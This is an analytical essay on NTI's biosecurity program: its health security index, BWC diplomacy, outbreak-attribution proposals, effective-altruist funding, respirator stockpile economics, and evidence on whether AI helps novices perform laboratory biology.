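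These changes are large, but they don't show that the index caused them. The report attributes the rise in detection to the priority that governments gave it after COVID-19. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had also been running a biosafety and biosecurity program since 2019. The average rose only from 31.0 to 32.4 between the 2019 and 2021 editions, before most of that investment could affect the scores, according to the Africa Health Security Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). Because the researchers count only public information, some of the later gain may come from governments publishing more. That is useful, since neighbours need to know what a country can do in an outbreak, but it isn't the same as adding capacity, such as a new laboratory.

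The pattern of gains is awkward for NTI bio because laboratories are improving faster than the rules that govern them. Across the continent, oversight of dual-use research averages just under 1.9 out of 100, and biosecurity averages 14.9. The only category to fall was risk environment, the one most closely linked to survival in the COVID-19 studies. The data end in January 2026, so they may miss the full effect of recent cuts in American and European aid.

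Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, who chaired the index's expert advisory group, said in NTI's announcement that "what gets measured gets done". If so, governments should be able to point to a law or budget they changed because of a low score. A handful of documented cases would be better evidence than the continental average. NTI is at least trying to use the data. In October 2026 it brought African ambassadors, American officials and philanthropists together to discuss where money should go, according to NTI's *Africa Health Security Index*. The African version doesn't rank countries, which makes it easier for governments to cooperate but less embarrassing for them to score badly.

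### Changing a state's decision to build a weapon

Preparedness scores may help a government that wants to prepare but lacks money or attention. They are no use against a government that secretly wants a biological weapon. The main barrier to that is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has been in force since 1975 but has no mechanism for verifying that members comply. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001.

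In 2021 Yassif set out NTI's approach on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, summarised its premise that outsiders might slow down a rich country committed to dangerous work, but can't stop it from buying the equipment and hiring the people. Yassif agreed, and argued that the way to prevent such a program is therefore to persuade the country not to want one.

Yassif described two main reasons why a state might develop biological weapons. It might fear that a rival already has a program, because states reveal little about their biodefence research. More transparency would calm mistaken fears and expose real violations. Or a state might see some military advantage in a biological weapon and think it could use one secretly. The remedy for that is a credible way to identify the attacker and hold it to account, so that leaders expect to be caught and punished. Yassif added that states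 aren't always rational. Scientists or agencies seeking bigger budgets might push for a program that their leaders never wanted.

The argument about fear is persuasive. Many Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too, and better information might have weakened their case. But transparency has limits in biology, because research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon, and an inspector who finds nothing suspicious may have visited the wrong building. Accountability is even harder, because a permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto any sanctions the Council proposed, even if investigators proved that it had used a biological weapon.

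Nathan Paxton, a senior director at NTI bio, applied the argument to artificial intelligence in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026. He drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and carry suspicion from one dispute into another. American politicians and AI executives talk of staying ahead in AI and locking China out, and some describe it as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Paxton worries that Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States might use its lead to develop biological weapons, and respond with a program of their own, even if the United States had no such plan. The two countries' beliefs about each other could then matter more than AI's actual capabilities.

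Paxton offers a theory of how this could happen but no evidence that Chinese officials think this way. The theory does expose a tension in NTI bio's own work. Restricting access to powerful biological AI keeps it from dangerous users, but a government denied access could see the restriction as an attempt to gain a military advantage. Joint safety testing with Chinese researchers is a sensible way to reduce that suspicion, though it probably has little effect on military planners.

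### Money and talks in Geneva

The BWC has also needed help paying its bills. Members' dues fund its meetings and small support staff, and when governments paid late, meetings were at risk. In 2018 the members created a Working Capital Fund to cover such shortfalls, and NTI helped create a way for private donors to contribute to it. This is typical of NTI's approach, because it is cheap and practical and doesn't require a major agreement between hostile states. But it doesn't fix the treaty's main weakness, which is that the BWC has no inspectors because its members haven't agreed to them.

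A dispute over a different fund suggests that private money may now be less welcome. In August 2026 the United States objected to letting a proposed BWC trust fund for international cooperation and assistance take money from sources other than member states. Every other delegation that spoke in the open session favoured a wider pool of donors, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the treaty specialist Richard Guthrie.

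The trust fund is part of a larger package. The BWC's 2022 Review Conference, a meeting that members hold about every five years, set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to help members with peaceful biology. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, some of it only informally. This progress could still be lost, because decisions need consensus and a state may abandon the paragraphs it has accepted if the whole package fails. Russia and Iran have raised objections, and the United States has questioned wording on whether future verification should be legally binding. Even a complete agreement would mostly lead to more talks about verification, since the draft proposes another working group to discuss it.

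The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A meeting of all member states on 14–16 December will set the dates of the next Review Conference, due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Who investigates an outbreak of unknown origin?

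The kind of deterrence Yassif described depends on someone being able to show where an outbreak came from. Two parts of the UN system could each do part of this. WHO investigates disease outbreaks, but it needs the cooperation of the country concerned and is not set up to investigate crimes. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack when a member state asks, but has no standing team of inspectors and has never used this mechanism for a suspected biological weapon.

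Neither the UN Secretary-General's mechanism nor WHO is well placed to investigate an outbreak that might be natural, accidental or deliberate. To use the Secretary-General's mechanism, a government has to allege an attack, perhaps before it has much evidence. If everyone waits for WHO instead, samples degrade and officials have time to destroy records. In July 2021, for example, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of its investigation into the origins of COVID-19, and when WHO's advisers reported in 2025, they still lacked data they had asked for.

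NTI proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in 2021 to fill the gap. It would sit in the UN Secretary-General's office and draw on experts from WHO and elsewhere in the UN, who would start gathering evidence early, without any government having to accuse another. WHO would carry on if the outbreak looked natural, and the Secretary-General's existing mechanism could take over if it looked deliberate. The design is sensible because it separates finding out what happened from assigning blame, at least for the first few weeks.

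The mechanism's weakness is that states could deny it access. A government that hid records from WHO could hide them from the new body too, and NTI cannot give UN experts a right of entry that states have withheld. China's record makes it likely to object, and other countries with secretive laboratories would have similar reasons. Public health officials might also fear that a security investigation would discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. Early analysis of genetic sequences and travel data would be useful even without a site visit, but these objections help explain why no government or UN body has created the mechanism. IBBIS did become an institution, but NTI could launch it without a vote by states.

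### Persuasion in Munich, and the monkeypox scenario

The idea of using exercises to examine this gap dates back to at least November 2018, when NTI bio, Johns Hopkins and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute gathered experts from 13 countries at Wilton Park, a British conference venue. NTI reported that their suggestions included identifying weaknesses in the world's response to a biological attack and testing them in tabletop exercises.

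NTI has used its exercises with the Munich Security Conference to show senior officials such gaps. In the March 2021 exercise, an unusual strain of monkeypox appeared in a fictional country called Brinia. Participants had to decide when to raise the alarm and how to respond as the virus spread. They later learned that terrorists had released a virus engineered in a poorly supervised laboratory. By the end, the fictional pandemic had killed more than 270 million people.

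The late revelation was good teaching because it made participants act without knowing the origin, which is the situation the Joint Assessment Mechanism is meant for. NTI's report on the exercise recommended the mechanism, along with a new international body for biotechnology safeguards, which NTI had already proposed in 2020. So the exercise was at least partly a way to win support for ideas NTI already held.

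In May 2022, a real monkeypox outbreak spread through Europe and North America. NTI's scenario had set its fictional attack in that month, and people online shared the report as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. NTI replied that the scenario was invented and that experts had known about the dangers of monkeypox for years. The real virus was far less deadly than the fictional one and showed no sign of engineering.

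The date and the familiar virus made the story vivid for the officials in the exercise, but to strangers who found the report a year later, these details looked like an admission that someone had planned the outbreak. Using an invented pathogen would reduce the risk of this misreading and teach officials almost as much. The misreading matters because governments need the public to believe them in an epidemic, and NTI's public warnings about engineered pandemics can feed the suspicion that somebody is planning one.

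## How effective-altruist funders see the problem, and why they fund NTI bio

NTI bio has relied heavily on funders from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its biosecurity staff worry most about pandemics that could kill nearly everyone, and they want the world to have masks and clean buildings ready in case prevention fails. Although NTI bio works mostly on prevention, Open Philanthropy has given it more than $25 million.

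### Why the worst case comes first

EA funders usually compare problems by how much harm is at stake (scale), how little others are doing (neglect) and how much extra money would help (tractability). Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the funder's biosecurity program, told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 percent within our lifetimes. He also cited an estimate that there are roughly even odds of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years.

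He gives the less likely event more attention because, by a rough calculation, its expected death toll is higher. A 1 percent chance of losing 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, so a 50 percent chance of a repeat equals 3.5 million, or perhaps 10 million if unreported deaths are included. Many effective altruists add that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, which makes the gap vastly larger.

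The ranking holds without that last step, but it depends on the 1 percent figure, and there is no past human extinction to estimate that from. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the average would fall to 800,000 deaths, and ordinary pandemics would matter more to anyone who doesn't count future generations.

Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* argues that the worst threats are also among the most neglected, so a donor's money does more good there. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, Chris Bakerlee, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's, counts about 160 people in the world who work full-time on reducing biological threats to humanity's existence. He leaves out people who do this work part-time, and the count would be far higher if it included everyone who fights ordinary epidemics. Neglect alone is a weak reason to give, since a field can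 also be small because most experts think the danger is remote.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave NTI $6 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* gives three main reasons: NTI's record on nuclear security and its skill in dealing with foreign governments, the funder's confidence in Beth Cameron, and NTI's apparent openness to working on global catastrophes. However, Open Philanthropy did "not expect NTI to share our degree of focus" on such work and predicted a moderate level of engagement.

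Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether NTI could carry out its plans. NTI planned work in China, norms for dual-use research and new ideas for disease surveillance, and it would have to hire people to do all this within three years. About $2.1 million of the grant was for staff, and $750,000 was for ideas NTI had not yet come up with. Open Philanthropy also thought other funders were unlikely to give the program much general support, so its money would pay for work that might not otherwise happen.

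Open Philanthropy thus knowingly backed an organisation with different priorities. The bargain makes sense, because a foundation can pay for talks with a foreign ministry but may struggle to get the ministry to turn up. In July 2018 it also gave money for the Global Health Security Index, according to NTI, although most of the index concerns ordinary preparedness. More grants followed:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
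|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $1,904,942 over three years | Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention; reducing threats from states through international dialogues | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | $8,000,000 over three years | The biosecurity program as a whole | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | Work on COVID-19 | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2021 | $1,250,000 over two years | Reducing global catastrophic biological risks | Open Philanthropy |
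| 2023 | $7,831,500 over three years | Safeguards for gene synthesis, the rules against biological weapons, and building the field | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy changed the 2020 figure in August of that year and again in January 2021, so older accounts may give a different amount. Including the 2017 grant, the total is about $25.5 million, not counting the money for the index. The three-year 2023 grant averages $2.6 million a year, a little over half of what NTI bio spent in 2025. It appears to be the latest grant. If so, NTI bio has to renew it or replace a large part of its budget when it ends in 2026.

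### How independent the endorsements are

Jaime Yassif investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy. She met Cameron and another senior NTI official several times and commented on NTI's draft budget. The grant page attributes to her the view that NTI was among the world's most effective organisations in its field. NTI then hired her, announcing her arrival together with the November 2018 grant, which paid for the projects she came to run. She later led the whole program.

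Claire Zabel, not Yassif, investigated the November 2018 grant. Yassif's 2017 assessment is weaker evidence than if she had never joined NTI, though such moves are common in a field this small, and someone who admires an organisation may well want to join it. Snyder-Beattie investigated the $8 million grant in 2020, when he could examine what NTI had done with the earlier money. That makes the renewal a better sign than the first grant, even though a former Open Philanthropy officer was by then on NTI's staff. NTI staff also reviewed several of the grant pages before publication, so those pages are unlikely to contain blunt criticism.

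Founders Pledge's recommendation of NTI bio largely repeats Open Philanthropy's judgement, so it adds less evidence than a second opinion normally would. Founders Pledge based the recommendation on the research and expertise of current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and quoted the 2017 grant page to support its statement that experts rate NTI highly. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to it. Its later decision to put $3 million into launching IBBIS is stronger evidence, because it followed Founders Pledge's own long investigation into catastrophic biological risks.

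### Four defences for when prevention fails

Snyder-Beattie's plan for surviving a catastrophe has four "pillars":

- personal protective equipment, above all good masks;
- "biohardened" buildings, where filters, ultraviolet light or disinfecting vapours keep the air safe for people to eat and sleep;
- detection systems that can find any spreading pathogen, including one that nobody has seen before;
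- medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, that scientists can develop quickly once they know what they are facing.

The plan uses masks, buildings and detection to gain time for medicines. It grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual method, in which a government lists dangerous pathogens and prepares a vaccine or drug for each. That method works tolerably well against natural outbreaks, but an attacker can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list or alter one that is. Soviet weapons scientists worked on plague that resisted 16 antibiotics and on a hybrid of smallpox and Ebola. Until recently, few lists would have included mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

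Vaccines also put the defender at a financial disadvantage. Snyder-Beattie points out that the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001, while a researcher made a closely related virus for about $100,000.

All pathogens share some weaknesses, however. They have to get into the body, and one that causes a global catastrophe has to infect a great many people, which gives others a chance to detect it. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, a roughly thousandfold rise. A system that detects the pathogen when 0.1 percent of people have caught it would then give about a month's warning before most of the world has. Growth slows as the pathogen runs out of people to infect, which adds a little time. The warning is useful only if people already have protective equipment to wear.

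### The respirator sum

Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A good one lets through about 1 in 100 particles, and if it has no exhalation valve, it also filters the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear valveless ones, about 1 in 10,000 particles gets through both masks. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, the most contagious virus known.

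Forty million respirators would be enough to meet most estimates of how many American workers must leave home to keep power, water and hospitals going. At $50 each, they would cost $2 billion. He is reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10, which would cut the total to $400 million. Over a 20-year shelf life, each $10 mask would cost 50 cents a year. These figures exclude storage and delivery.

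The 10,000-fold figure assumes that both people keep their masks on and that both masks fit, with no beard breaking the seal. He says the model he prefers fits about 90 percent of faces on the first try, which would leave 4 million of the 40 million workers needing help or another mask.

How long people keep their masks on matters even more than how well the masks fit. If two colleagues spend an eight-hour shift together and take off their masks for the same five minutes to eat, they are unprotected for about 1 percent of the shift. Their overall reduction in exposure falls from 10,000-fold to roughly 100-fold, because almost all the exposure happens in those five minutes. The plan therefore needs clean rooms as well as masks. Snyder-Beattie estimates that a disinfecting vapour in an ordinary ventilated room would cut airborne pathogens about 30-fold, far less than the 10,000-fold that experiments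 have achieved in favourable conditions.

The calculation also changes for mirror bacteria. If they spread through soil and dust, there would be no infected person to mask, so a worker outdoors would have only the 100-fold protection of a single respirator. Snyder-Beattie thinks that might be enough but isn't sure.

### Persuading people and protecting them

The four pillars and NTI bio's method differ in more than their equipment.

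| | NTI bio's method | The four pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Event feared | Any very damaging outbreak, up to a global catastrophe | An engineered pandemic that could end civilisation |
| Whose behaviour has to change | Governments, scientists, funders and companies that could enable or start a catastrophe | Manufacturers, building managers and the workers who keep essential services running |
| Role of governments | Indispensable, as makers of laws and treaties | Valuable as buyers and distributors, though philanthropists could pay for part of the plan |
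| Measure of success | Rules adopted, institutions that last, better national scores | Masks in storage, tested protection, how early a system detects an outbreak |

EA funders also try to estimate the risk itself. Snyder-Beattie and Alley, in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, looked for projects that might each cut catastrophic biological risk by about 1 percent in relative terms. If the risk of extinction is 2 percent, a project that lowers it to 1.98 percent saves an expected 1.6 million lives. Nobody can observe such a change. A laboratory can at least test a mask, but NTI cannot compare the world with its DNA screening tool to a world without it.

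Gaps in prevention, such as suppliers that don't screen and governments that refuse inspectors, are the main reason to doubt that NTI's method is enough. Bakerlee thinks most preventive work is more likely to fall short than physical defences, except for efforts to stop mirror bacteria, but he would rank prevention among the best investments if it succeeded.

A defender of NTI can reply that prevention doesn't have to be perfect. If checks stop half of the people who would otherwise cause a catastrophe, they prevent half of those catastrophes, including the deaths that would occur before masks arrived. The checks are also cheap, since the $2 billion for respirators would fund NTI bio at its 2025 level for about 400 years.

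Physical defences have their own weakness. Stockpiled masks protect nobody until someone recognises the emergency, delivers them and persuades workers to wear them. Forty million respirators would also leave out most Americans and everyone abroad. Snyder-Beattie answers that most people could stay at home while essential workers kept society running, and that hardly anyone would be careless about a disease that killed nearly everyone who caught it.

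That seems right for a disease that kills quickly. It is less convincing for one of the cases he fears most, a virus that spreads for years before it makes people ill, as HIV does, but through the air. Workers would have to wear masks for months because officials told them to, before they knew anyone who was sick. The plan would then depend on governments having agreed in advance how to act and on their citizens believing them, so it would need some of the work NTI bio does.

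### The same money pays for both

Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and said it took most of his budget. His program funds work on DNA screening and AI model safeguards. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, which had a May 2026 deadline, covered masks and clean air as well as technology safeguards and governance. Founders Pledge's strategy favours equipment that works against any pathogen, but the organisation gave $3 million to IBBIS and only $150,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on pandemic defence technology. These funders still spend more on prevention, so the four pillars are best seen as a backup.

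People from NTI have moved the other way. In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan for American biosecurity. Cameron contributed writing on tracing the source of outbreaks and on international cooperation, and Ernest Moniz, who became NTI's chief executive in 2017, was an adviser. *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends mandatory DNA screening, tests of AI models before release and talks with China, all close to NTI's agenda. It also recommends nationwide wastewater monitoring and money to deploy protective equipment quickly, and it calls relying only on prevention unrealistic.

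Their central idea is that a country is a less attractive target if it can detect an attack early and recover quickly. Such resilience could discourage an attack even if nobody could prove who was responsible, unlike the threat of punishment that Yassif wanted to make credible. Resilience should influence a government that wants to gain an advantage from a weapon. It would have less effect on a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible, though better defences would still reduce the number it killed.

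### Is the amateur attacker a distraction?

Some scholars think NTI and its EA funders overrate the threat from terrorists and lone attackers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, stresses tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. Even well-funded state programs struggled to turn published science into working weapons, because the necessary skills belonged to particular people and teams. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons, according to Snyder-Beattie, but its biological attacks failed.

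If this is right, DNA screening prevents fewer disasters than its supporters hope, since few amateurs would manage to make a pathogen even if they had the DNA. NTI's efforts to dissuade states would matter more. Respirators would be just as useful, because they work the same way whoever made the pathogen.

The worry is that AI could supply the missing skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time with some of their safety filters switched off.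 Participants received no technical instruction.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The people with AI got further on average, and more of them had completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

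So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had it easier than an attacker would, because they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But one result counts against the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

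Sources interpret the wider evidence differently. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says controlled trials showed significant gains for people with modest scientific backgrounds. According to Hong and colleagues, most of the earlier public studies tested planning on paper or searching for information, which involve much less of the practical skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind.

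The models in the trial are also well out of date. One of them was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had adopted stricter protections for it because the company could no longer rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The trial suggests that the danger from novices was then modest. By June 2026 Anthropic was more worried about skilled users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* treats the company's Mythos 5 model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but said this was much less clear than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it again found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

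These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they cover what a model can do, not how many people would misuse it. They also concern a well-resourced team, whereas the trial tested novices. Such a team can hire people who already have the laboratory skills the novices lacked and who can tell when an AI model's advice is wrong. It is also harder for DNA screening to stop, because it may own a synthesiser or look exactly like a legitimate customer.
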